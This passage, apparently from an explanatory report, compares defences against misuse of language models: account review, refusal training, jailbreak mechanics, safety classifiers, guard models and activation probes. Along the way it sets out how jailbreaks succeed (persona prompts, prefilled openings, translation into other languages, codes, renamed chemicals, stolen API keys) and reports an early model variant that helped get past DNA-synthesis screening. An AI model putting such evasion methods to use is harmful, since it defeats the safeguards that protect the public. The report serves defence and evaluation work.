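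These results don't show how well such a detector would work on ordinary customers. The study includes no harmless accounts, so it gives no false positive rate. Anthropic had already banned all 832 accounts, and chose them because they had enough detail to analyse. The company also devised the risk score, which relies partly on Anthropic's classifiers.

Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic has since expanded its classifiers and probes, immediately blocks some clearly prohibited requests, and is developing ways to detect agents that carry out many steps on their own. Businesses that run agents may soon have similar tools. In *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks*, Townsend (2026) describes Project Quarry, a language Cisco released in October for writing rules that detect attacks made up of harmless-looking actions. Such a rule might flag an agent that lists a company's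 servers, tries passwords on them and then compresses a large number of files.

Later review is less useful against fast attacks. The credential theft in Google's September report took less than six hours, so a team that checked suspicious accounts once a day could have found it only after it was over. Software can check a session while it is running, but it has less of the session to judge from.

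Attackers can also make an account's history misleading. Google's May report describes relay services that combine many accounts and hide each user's traffic pattern, as well as software that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. An operator that looks at only one account may see only part of an attack, as with a detector that processes only one message. Google suggests looking for network data associated with the relays, which could link accounts that otherwise appear unrelated.

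Attackers can also pose as legitimate customers by using stolen API keys, the codes that identify paying customers to the service. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. The attacker's software switched between keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. If a key belongs to an established company, the company's long and innocent record makes the attacker look more trustworthy. If the operator notices the attack, it has to cancel the key without shutting out the customer it was stolen from.

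## Training the model itself to refuse

Refusal training changes how the model itself responds, so it works from the first message of any account. Account review needs a history to examine, and an attacker using a stolen key can appear under the key owner's history instead of their own.

### The June 2023 update

The WildChat logs contain something close to a natural experiment on changing the model. In April and May 2023, the chatbot's turns were toxic more often than the users' turns. After June, the users' turns were toxic more often, and *WildChat* attributes this reversal mainly to an update of OpenAI's models on June 27. Creo and colleagues measured the change in replies as a Cliff's delta of −0.217. Ignoring ties, this means a randomly chosen reply from after the change was less toxic than one from before it about 61% of the time. Replies changed very little in other months, except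 for a small rise in toxicity in the last one. Users' messages showed no clear trend in toxicity or complexity.

If people kept asking for the same things and received fewer toxic answers, the cause was probably something OpenAI changed. This supports the view that a developer can reduce harmful output by changing the model, without catching or deterring anyone. It doesn't show that refusal training was responsible, because an update can also change a model's general style.

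The fall in toxicity may have another explanation. Creo and colleagues date it to June, but an update on June 27 could affect only the last four days of that month. If the fall really came between June and July, it coincided with the suspension of WildChat's GPT-4 service. WildChat's creators suspended the service for lack of money, and it had no traffic from July to October. Judging by the totals for each model version, GPT-4 could have handled about a fifth of the earlier conversations. If it wrote explicit stories more readily than GPT-3.5, or its users asked for more of them, its absence would have lowered toxicity without any update.

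The changes in user toxicity averaged only −0.04, but their standard deviation was 0.18, nearly as large as the fall in the toxicity of replies. Part of that fall could therefore have happened because users were less toxic that month.

Shen and colleagues sent the same jailbreak prompts to successive versions of GPT-3.5. The success rate barely changed with the June version and fell sharply only with the November one. The June update seems to have made the model's language milder while hardly affecting whether it answered forbidden questions. An operator who judged the update by toxicity scores alone would have overestimated how much protection it gave.

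### How refusal training works

After its first round of training, a language model continues text, and it may continue a request for a poison as readily as a request for a bread recipe. Developers then teach it to refuse harmful requests through several stages of training.

Developers begin with example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. Training makes the model more likely to produce each word of the example replies. The model learns what a refusal looks like and roughly when to give one, but the examples cover only a tiny part of what people will ask. It may learn an overly simple rule, such as refusing whenever a message mentions killing, and then decline to explain how to kill a frozen computer program.

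Preference training uses comparisons instead of model answers. The model writes two replies to the same request, and a human rater picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each reply a score *r*. The usual assumption is that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends on the difference between their scores:

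P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a reply that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. The main model then writes many new replies, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the earlier version discourages strange text that the reward model overrates. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human judgements of harmfulness with those of a model that compared replies using written principles.

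Raters reward replies for being helpful as well as harmless, so preference training teaches the model both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them.

Adversarial training adds requests from people or programs trying to break the model. When an attack succeeds, the developers pair it with a safe reply, train the model on the pair, and attack again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September, describes an automated attacker called GPT-Red. OpenAI uses it to train models to resist malicious instructions while still completing legitimate tasks. The legitimate tasks matter because a model trained only on attacks could learn to refuse anything unusual.

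In all these stages the model has to infer the rules from examples or scores. In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) taught the rules directly to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They gave a model the relevant safety policy with a request and had it reason about how the policy applied. A second model, which also had the policy, selected the good answers. The researchers then removed the policy from the requests and trained the model to produce the same reasoning and answers, so it had to memorize the policy.

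Guan and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning. The judge could read the policy and the answer but not the reasoning, because rewarding the reasoning might teach a model to hide its real thinking. They reported that the method made models harder to jailbreak and reduced wrongful refusals.

A model that can only comply or refuse has to guess what the user intends. In OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) trained models to give the most helpful answer that is still safe. The reward multiplies a score for helpfulness by a score for safety. Suppose someone asks about a poison, and both scores run from 0 to 1. A full recipe might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An explanation of the symptoms and when to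 call an ambulance might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model then has less need to work out whether the user means harm.

This suits cases where a user's claim of permission is impossible to check, but the part of an answer that looks safe can still help an attacker. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the independent evaluator SecureBio tested whether the model would help someone get dangerous sequences past the screening done by companies that make DNA to order. An early variant sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio warns that such help could still work for a dangerous sequence.

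### Why role manipulation can still work

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) offered two explanations for the failures of safety training.

The first is competing objectives. Training has taught the model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a jailbreak sets the first two against the third. A prompt like Do Anything Now strictly instructs the model to play a character. A refusal would disobey those instructions and be an unlikely next line in the scene. If safety training has the weaker influence, the model answers. An authorisation claim works a little differently, because it makes helping look permitted as well as obedient.

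The second explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from an enormous range of text, including many languages and formats, but its safety training covers much less. The model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it. When this happens, it complies because nothing in the request triggers a refusal, not because its training to obey outweighed its safety training.

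Wei and colleagues used these ideas to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. At least one attack succeeded for every request in a set taken from the companies' own red-teaming. The explanations therefore predicted weaknesses well, though there may be other causes too. They also argued that making models larger would not solve the problem, because a larger model still has competing objectives and can understand more kinds of disguised requests than a smaller one. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

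Developers have responded to competing objectives by training models to rank them. A model receives conflicting messages and earns a reward for obeying the one with the higher authority. OpenAI reports that in its tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of user attempts to override system or developer instructions. This is an impressive result on a fairly clear-cut task. Deciding whether a thriller contains too much real chemistry is harder, because the user may never contradict an instruction. Safe completions help there by reducing the conflict, since a model can stay in character and continue the plot without supplying a working recipe.

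Adversarial training reduces mismatched generalisation by covering more kinds of disguise, but attackers need only one that it has missed. Deliberative alignment is more general because a model that has worked out what a disguised request means can apply the policy to that meaning, using the same ability it would have needed to answer. This comes close to what Wei and colleagues asked for, provided that the model consults the policy before it focuses on the task.

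### Refusals that depend on the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after safety training and found that refusal training could be shallow. It had changed the models' behaviour mostly in the first few words of a reply. Even a model with no safety training became much safer when the researchers started its reply with a typical refusal phrase, because the natural way to continue from that phrase is to refuse.

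Attackers can also exploit the same dependence. When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, safety-trained models often continued it. Users of an ordinary chat window can't write the model's reply, but the goal-conflicting attacks in the Rome challenge tried to achieve a similar effect by telling the model how to begin. Persona prompts can also have this effect if they require the character to announce itself before answering. By the time the model reaches the harmful content, it is past the point where it learned to refuse.

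Qi and colleagues trained a model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, to teach it to stop partway. Attacks in which the researchers supplied the opening of the reply succeeded about half the time on a small Llama 2 model before this training and less than 5% of the time afterward. Reasoning models have a further advantage because they can consider the request before writing the first visible word. But an attacker can try to influence that reasoning, for example with a false claim that the model accepts as a premise.

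### Plain requests and disguised ones

A model can look safe because it refuses plain requests, yet comply when someone disguises them. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) measured the difference in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* They sent 200 harmful requests from HarmBench to six models in ten languages, first unchanged and then with each of two published jailbreaks. GPT-4o judged whether the replies were unsafe, and native speakers checked 100 replies in each language except Swahili.

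| Model | Plain request, English | First jailbreak, English | Second jailbreak, English | Second jailbreak, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 61% | 15% | 32.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6% | 6% | 0% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 80% | 99% | 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2% | 59.5% | 99.5% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 74% | 94.5% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% | 66.5% | 47.5% | 77% |

GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 8 of the 200 plain English requests and to 122 of them under the first jailbreak. The topics were the same, so the difference reflects the form of the request. Plain requests can therefore be a misleading safety test. The larger Qwen model had the lowest rate of unsafe answers to them in English, but the highest under the second jailbreak.

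Claude Sonnet 4 was the exception in English. It was no less safe under the first jailbreak than with plain requests, and it gave no unsafe answers under the second. Atil and colleagues found that it often seemed to detect the jailbreak, and was then more likely to refuse than if the request had been plain.

That resistance did not carry over to other languages. Under the second jailbreak, Sonnet 4 gave unsafe answers to 45% of requests in Chinese and 44% in Turkish. In one example, it refused in English to explain how to disable the tracking device on a rental scooter, but in Turkish it gave instructions and described them as fictional. This looks like mismatched generalisation, since the model could understand the request in both languages but recognised the disguise in only one. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers under the same jailbreak was 5% in Turkish and 82% in Bengali, so an operator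 can't assume that the same language is always the weak point.

With plain requests, models tended to be safest in languages with plenty of training data, such as English, but under the first jailbreak English was the least safe language. The smaller Qwen model answered unsafely 80% of the time in English but only 12% in Swahili. One likely reason is that a model must understand a disguise to be misled by it. The study counted only unsafe replies, so a confused reply would not have counted against the model.

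GPT-4o judged the answers, including its own. Its errors could shift these percentages by several points, but are unlikely to explain a rise from 4% to 61%.

### Models released in 2026

OpenAI has published jailbreak results for models much newer than GPT-4o and Sonnet 4. It tested GPT-6 Astra without the classifiers that protect the public version, so the results mostly reflect refusal training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test that Anthropic reported in early 2025, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a Claude model without classifiers, but the prompts were different, so comparing the results doesn't directly measure progress.

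The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol probably overstates the new model's improvement. In the system card's tests against a fixed set of jailbreaks, OpenAI used prompts that attacker models had written specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, and an older model is bound to do badly on those. If the 59% comes from a similar set, the choice of prompts accounts for part of the improvement.

OpenAI also made the system card's test more demanding by taking half of the prompts from an attacker model that had played no part in producing Astra's training data. A model that had only memorised the attacks in its training would do badly on that half. OpenAI reports high refusal rates across the tests and takes them as evidence that the training worked. But the attackers were OpenAI's own, and people outside the company may think of attacks that its software would not produce.

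A fixed set of prompts also can't adapt after a refusal, as a person would, so OpenAI ran a second test with attackers that adjust their approach over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. This is a much harder standard than an average refusal rate, because even a small chance of failure adds up over many attempts. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, against attackers quite unlike those in its training.

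Astra's training also uses information from outside the conversation. The model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk. This partly makes up for a weakness of refusal training: the model can't check a claim of permission. A user who has repeatedly asked for help with break-ins may get a refusal where a new customer with the same story would get an answer. This approach depends on OpenAI assessing accounts correctly, which stolen keys make harder.

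Outside tests allow some comparison between developers. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the red-teaming company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single attempt will obtain help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, Gemini's figure was 6.2%. Gray Swan describes these as tests of safeguards. If the companies' classifiers were switched on during the tests, the models alone would be easier to break than these figures suggest.

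All such figures depend on what counts as a success, and automated judges often disagree about that. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which used automated attacks on three Anthropic models, counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models classified it that way. This rule excludes many replies that sound compliant but contain nothing useful, but it also excludes real successes that two or more judges misclassify.

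A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on any of these jailbreak tests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore introduced a safety index, on December 1, that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Part of the index tests whether refusals hold under common jailbreak techniques. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on both counts, handling harmful requests more safely and refusing fewer harmless ones.

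Newer models don't always refuse more reliably than older ones. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card for OpenAI's November models, reports that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse during development. The company responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse. If the models now refuse more of them, attackers will have to disguise their requests more thoroughly, but some legitimate users will be refused too.

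SecureBio found a larger lapse in the same model in the DNA-screening test described above, though the requests were not described as jailbreaks. With the biological classifiers off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every request, but the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30, and on November 6 it received updated variants, including one that refused every request without the classifiers. It describes all the variants as the same underlying model with different safeguard settings, so the repair may have come from those settings and not from further training. In the variants with production safeguards, the classifiers blocked every request throughout the testing.

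## The same model with and without classifiers

SecureBio's comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra with and without classifiers was a narrow test of an unfinished model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic made the same kind of comparison with thousands of jailbreak attempts. Refusal training alone stopped few of them, and adding classifiers stopped nearly all the rest. Other researchers' results are more mixed, because the classifiers that anyone can download or rent vary greatly in quality.

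### From a written list to a trained classifier

Sharma and colleagues start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. For chemical weapons, the model may explain school chemistry and list common medicines, but may not discuss how to obtain or purify restricted chemicals. Both kinds of example are necessary because a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry would probably block homework questions too.

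A language model without refusal training then turns the list into examples, because an ordinary model would decline to write many of them. The unrestricted model writes requests covering every category, followed by harmful and harmless replies to each, and a second model removes any refusals. Software translates and rewords the examples, varies the system prompt and applies known jailbreak techniques. The unrestricted model also uses descriptions of these techniques to write new attacks, some of them spread over several turns. Further harmless examples come from contractors, not from customers' conversations.

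Removing the refusals may also have prevented a common error. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined training data for guard models, ready-made classifiers that a business can place around its own chatbot. In two datasets, if a reply to a harmful prompt contained a refusal phrase, it was nearly always labeled "harmless". A guard can therefore learn to treat a refusal phrase as a sign of safety, even when the reply goes on to give harmful content. Persona prompts that ask for two answers can produce replies of this kind.

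Anthropic's system used two classifiers, both of them language models with further training. The input classifier reads the prompt. It also learned to block requests for answers in code, which the second classifier might not understand. That second one, the output classifier, reads only the reply and scores it after every token. Let *y* be 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let *p(t)* be the classifier's estimate, after *t* tokens, of the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. Training minimises

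−Σ [*y* log *p(t)* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p(t)*)]

together with a term that preserves the model's ability to predict the next token. The sum covers every point in the reply, so the classifier does better if it recognises a harmful answer early. When the score crosses a threshold, the software stops the reply. It can't take back that decision, so the researchers gradually replaced the current score in training with the highest score so far.

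### Thousands of difficult prompts

For the main test, Sharma and colleagues combined published jailbreaks, attacks from their own red-teaming and ways of disguising text, all aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. They sent the prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without classifiers. Anthropic's summary of the research gives the results for 10,000 prompts.

| | Refusal training alone | With classifiers added |
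|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 86% | 4.4% |
| Extra computing | none | 23.7% |
| Extra refusals in 5,000 customer conversations | none | 0.38 percentage points |

The classifiers reduced the number of successful attempts by about 95%. They also refused about 19 more conversations, too few to be statistically significant, but at that rate a service with a million conversations a day would have 3,800 more refusals daily. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry.

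The table shows what classifiers add to a model that already has refusal training. The researchers did not test classifiers on an unrestricted model here, so the table doesn't show what would happen if classifiers replaced that training. An operator who relied on these classifiers alone would also have had no protection against requests about fraud or malware, because they covered only chemical weapons.

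The researchers kept only prompts that had obtained harmful answers from an unrestricted model. This is reasonable, because a prompt too garbled for any model to answer is not a useful test, but it means that 86% is not the chance that an ordinary user's attempt would have succeeded. People had also developed many of the attacks specifically to defeat refusal training, which put that training at a disadvantage in the test. The figure describes a model from 2024, and newer models such as GPT-6 Astra probably resist more attempts through training alone.

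The 4.4% may be slightly too low. Sharma and colleagues chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attempts as possible in their jailbreak dataset, within limits on false positives. If that dataset included the test prompts, the thresholds would have favoured the classifiers, though adjusting two thresholds can't improve a result much. It is also unclear which prompts the result covers, because the paper attributes it to attempts held out of training but describes a held-out set of 5,681, not 10,000.

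Another experiment comes closer to measuring each defence separately. The researchers ran a random tenth of the prompts from an earlier red-teaming programme through four versions of the system.

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No refusal training | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

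Refusal training prevented about one success in eight, and the input classifier then prevented about six in seven of the rest. The first figure is low partly because participants had often changed the meaning of the questions to avoid being blocked, so even the unrestricted model gave them little harmful detail. They had also written the prompts for a model with refusal training, and had presumably dropped approaches that it refused. The comparison therefore understates how much refusal training would prevent in a random set of attempts.

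### People trying to break the system

The prompts in that experiment came from a bounty programme for a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic estimates that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it over two months. They submitted 113 reports, none of which showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gave. No single report contained more than five answers at full detail, and the most successful participant obtained six across all their reports.

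Many of the best reports exploited the automatic grader. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others obtained answers that earned points by being very long. One report's apparent universal jailbreak benefited from a software bug that released up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

The prototype would have been unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Its designers had set the thresholds to stop as many attacks as possible. They later expanded the list of permitted content, recalibrated the thresholds and switched to a smaller, cheaper model for the classifiers. A version of the improved system that covered the same subjects as the prototype refused about 1.74% of traffic and did even better on the bounty prompts. Heavy blocking therefore doesn't explain the whole result, although nobody in the programme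 had tried to break the improved version.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a system with classifiers to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nearly 14,000 people tried. The 339 who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline, because that participant had to supply parts of the last answer. Successful methods included codes, role play and replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words.

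A grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, an advantage a real attacker would lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could have updated them. Even so, the demonstration showed that determined people could beat the system within days. Cunningham and colleagues report that later red-teaming of this generation of classifiers found four jailbreaks that worked on every target question, and that the classifiers' cost and refusal rate had limited their use.

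Neither event had a control group that attacked the same model without classifiers for the same rewards. The results therefore show how much effort it took to break the combined system, but not how much of that effort was due to the classifiers.

### The same model as chatbot and detector

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) sent models a set of questions and separately asked the same models whether each question was harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the questions it correctly classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. These results support the idea that detection is easier when the model doesn't also have to be helpful.

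Some of those answers may have been safe, since a model can respond to a dangerous question with a warning or general information. Using a model as a detector also causes false alarms. Mariaccia and colleagues compared several general models with products made for detection.

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Plain harmful requests caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% |
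| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% |
| Mistral Large | 64.4% | 87.0% | 10.6% |
| NeMo (NVIDIA) | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% |

(The paper's own table has the first two headings the other way round, but its results by topic show that this order is correct.)

LLM Guard and Prompt Guard seem to detect the form of a jailbreak rather than the harm in the request. They would be poor protection for a model with no refusal training, but could be useful alongside a model that has it, which usually handles plain requests well and disguised ones badly. However, both did poorly with simple encodings, so an attacker could evade them by choosing a disguise they don't detect.

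These products and models are now old. *BELLS-O* (2026), the successor to this benchmark, covers 33 systems from 17 developers and adds cost and delay to the comparison. It notes that an earlier index of 24 systems came from a vendor whose own products led most categories.

### Guard models against many kinds of attack

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), three of whom later co-wrote the Constitutional Classifiers paper, tried to stop models from doing just one forbidden thing, helping someone make a bomb. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, they tested safety-trained models, models with extra adversarial training and several classifiers. Every defence failed against at least one attack.

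Adversarial training worked well on attacks like those in the training data. An automated attacker obtained 338 suspicious replies from the original GPT-3.5 but only one, a false alarm, from three retrained versions. However, a simple request framed as a question about criminal justice still worked on the retrained versions in 10% to 60% of tries. Among the existing classifiers, a prompted GPT-4o did best, resisting everything the researchers tried on it except text written to mislead the classifier itself.

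The study used different standards for the two kinds of defence. A model failed if any attack succeeded, while a classifier failed if blocking every successful attack would also have meant refusing more than 5% of harmless instructions. The study therefore shows that both could be broken, but not which was stronger.

*SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) later measured both on one scale, testing guards on Llama 3, which has substantial refusal training, and on Vicuna, which has much less. The table gives average attack success rates, calculated from the paper's results for nine attacks. (The paper's printed average for Vicuna without a guard is 64.9%, which doesn't match the individual results.) The guard in the table is the best one tested, a version of GuardReasoner that reasons about the prompt before deciding.

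| | Llama 3 8B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No guard, all nine attacks | 23.7% | 62.3% |
| With guard, all nine attacks | 13.5% | 15.6% |
| No guard, without X-Teaming | 15.2% | 58.1% |
| With guard, without X-Teaming | 3.7% | 5.8% |

Vicuna with the guard did better than Llama 3 without it, so a good detector more than made up for weak refusal training. Of these tests, this one comes closest to using detection in place of training. The models differ in other ways, though, and the researchers adapted several of the attacks to each one, so the comparison isn't clean. The best result still came from using detection and refusal training together.

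X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan an attack and revise it over many turns, succeeded more than 90% of the time on both models, with or without this guard. Guards that read the whole conversation did no better. One other method reduced X-Teaming's success to 64% on Llama 3 but had almost no effect on Vicuna. The guard's reasoning also made it one of the slowest in the study, and it used the most memory.

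Guards that came in two versions wrongly flagged fewer harmless requests when they read the reply as well as the prompt. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, WildGuard's false positive rate was above 10% when it read only the prompt and below 5% when it also read the reply.

Commercial filters also involve this trade-off between catching attacks and annoying users. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares three cloud platforms in early 2025, using the same language model behind each. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products. The first platform's input filter blocked 65 of 123 jailbreak prompts and 1 of 1,000 harmless ones. The second blocked 112 jailbreak prompts and 6 harmless ones, and the third blocked 114 and 131. The third platform caught two more jailbreak prompts than the second but blocked 125 more harmless ones, most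 of them about mathematics.

Unit 42 then switched off the input filters to test the output filters, which blocked no more than two of the 123 replies on any platform. In many cases the model had already refused, so there was nothing to block. Some prompts the input filters caught would therefore have failed anyway, as in the invented example at the start. But the output filters also missed some harmful replies.

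A guard that performs well on known attacks may also be a poor choice for new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guard models and found that Qwen3Guard-8B was the best at handling known patterns but not the best at generalising to new ones. Two of the other guards sometimes wrote harmful material themselves instead of classifying it. Operators should therefore never show users a guard's raw output.

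### How much the defences overlap

Two defences are most useful together if they fail on different attempts. Suppose shares *p* and *q* of the attempts get past each one, and the correlation between their failures is *ρ*. If both judge the same prompts, the share that gets past both is

*pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

If two safeguards each miss 20% of jailbreak attempts and their failures are unrelated, 4% of attempts get past both. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, 12% do. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) uses the formula behind these figures to study seven safeguards around Vicuna, including a guard model, filters for odd-looking text and a system prompt that encourages refusal.

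The guard model reduced the success rate of one automated attack from 74% to 3%, while the next best safeguard only reduced it to 65%. When a different attacker rewrote its prompts after each failure, 19% got past the guard, even though this attacker had a thirtieth of the first one's search budget. A low success rate for one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence that other kinds will fail.

The safeguards tended to fail on the same forbidden requests, but this overlap was no clearer than the overlap between the requests on which two separate attacks succeeded against the unprotected model. Much of it may simply mean that some requests are easier to get answered than others. False refusals also accumulated across the layers, which together refused 83% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, although the researchers had set each adjustable layer to block only 1% of ordinary instructions.

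Refusal training and detection overlap, because developers can use a classifier to train the model. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes rewarding the small model Qwen3-4B whenever the Qwen3Guard classifier judged its replies safe. The model soon produced only replies that a different classifier judged safe, but it refused 96.6% of the test prompts. When the reward also covered helpfulness and penalised refusals, 98.1% of replies were judged safe, up from 64.7% before training, and the refusal rate was only 5.3%. A larger model acting as judge put the safe share at 86.5%, so the size of the improvement depends on the judge. With this approach, the classifier runs during training and does not have to check every message afterwards.

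### Choosing between them

The tests support using both defences when the operator can. A developer who can retrain the model may still find a classifier easier to update. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues found that training a model on successful attacks did not reliably protect it in other settings, such as when a request moved from text to code. When they found a weakness in the classifiers, they could change the written list, generate new examples and retrain them without collecting data by hand.

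| | Refusal training | Separate classifier |
|---|---|---|
| What it can see | The operator's instructions, the conversation and the reply so far | The prompt, the reply or both, depending on the design |
| Cost | High before release and repeated for each new model, but little extra per reply | Cheaper to train, but uses extra computing on every message (23.7% in Anthropic's 2025 test) |
| Speed of update | Slow, because developers must retrain the model and check its other abilities again | Faster, because operators can change the threshold at once and retrain the classifier separately |
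| New patterns | Often fails on unfamiliar disguises, though models that reason about the rules do better | Varies widely between classifiers; reading the reply can help when the prompt is disguised, unless the reply is disguised too |
| Access to the model | Requires the ability to change the model | Works on text from a rented model, but probes need the model's internal activations |

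## Screening live traffic with a probe and a second classifier

Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed for every conversation, although very few customers ask about chemical weapons. In January 2026 the company's researchers published Constitutional Classifiers++, a design that needs less computing. A probe scores every exchange, and a separate classifier reads only those the probe flags as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues developed the design in steps and paid people to attack the system at each one, so their results show roughly what each change contributed.

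### Reading the prompt and the reply together

The earlier system used one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply, so it could miss harm that was apparent only from the two together. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which scores the prompt and then each new part of the reply, using everything before it as context. The software stores its earlier calculations so that it doesn't reprocess the whole prompt each time.

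The exchange classifier needed no special training. The researchers took the kind of classifier they already used on prompts, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, and ran it on the reply as well as the prompt. This took 50% more compute than the separate prompt and reply classifiers, because the earlier reply classifier was a smaller model.

To compare the two systems, the researchers asked people to find a single strategy that would get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of an unprotected model's answer. A strategy that worked on more than five of the eight questions was classed as a "high-risk vulnerability". Participants found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to the older system and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, which is about half the rate per query.

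The rate is based on only two cases, and the exchange classifier would have done this well about one time in four even if the systems were equally strong. The time participants needed to find jailbreaks is further evidence in its favour. On the older system, the four jailbreaks that worked on every question took an average of 27 hours to find, by the participants' own estimates. The only one found for the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

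### Paying for the expensive check only when it is needed

Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the compute needed with a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. A false alarm at the screening stage uses some extra compute, but the user still gets an answer if the second classifier doesn't flag the exchange. The operator can therefore set a low screening threshold and catch more attempts without refusing more people.

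In the first cascade, one language model screened every exchange and passed about 10% of traffic to a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, which was more accurate but cost about three times as much to run. If Haiku costs one unit per exchange it reads, screening costs 0.33 units per exchange and Haiku adds an average of 0.1, so screening accounted for about 77% of the total cost. With newer models and more efficient software, this cascade cost less than a fifth as much as the exchange classifier, but any large further saving had to come from cheaper screening.

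Screening with a probe takes very little compute. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to Haiku, which cuts average compute from 0.43 units to about 0.055, roughly the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

### How the probe works

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to predict the next token. The activations contain information about what the text means, because the model needs that information to continue the text. The protected model computes the activations anyway, so a probe can reuse them.

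Let ψ(*t*) be the activations from all the layers at token *t*, joined into one list. The probe multiplies each number by a weight that it learned in training, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*:

*z*(*t*) = *W* · ψ(*t*) + *b*

The score *z*(*t*) can be any number, positive or negative. A standard function turns it into an estimated probability that the exchange is harmful:

*p*(*t*) = σ(*z*(*t*)) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*(*t*))

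A score of 0 means 50%, a score of 3 means about 95%, and a score of −4 means about 2%.

Running a probe takes very little computing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

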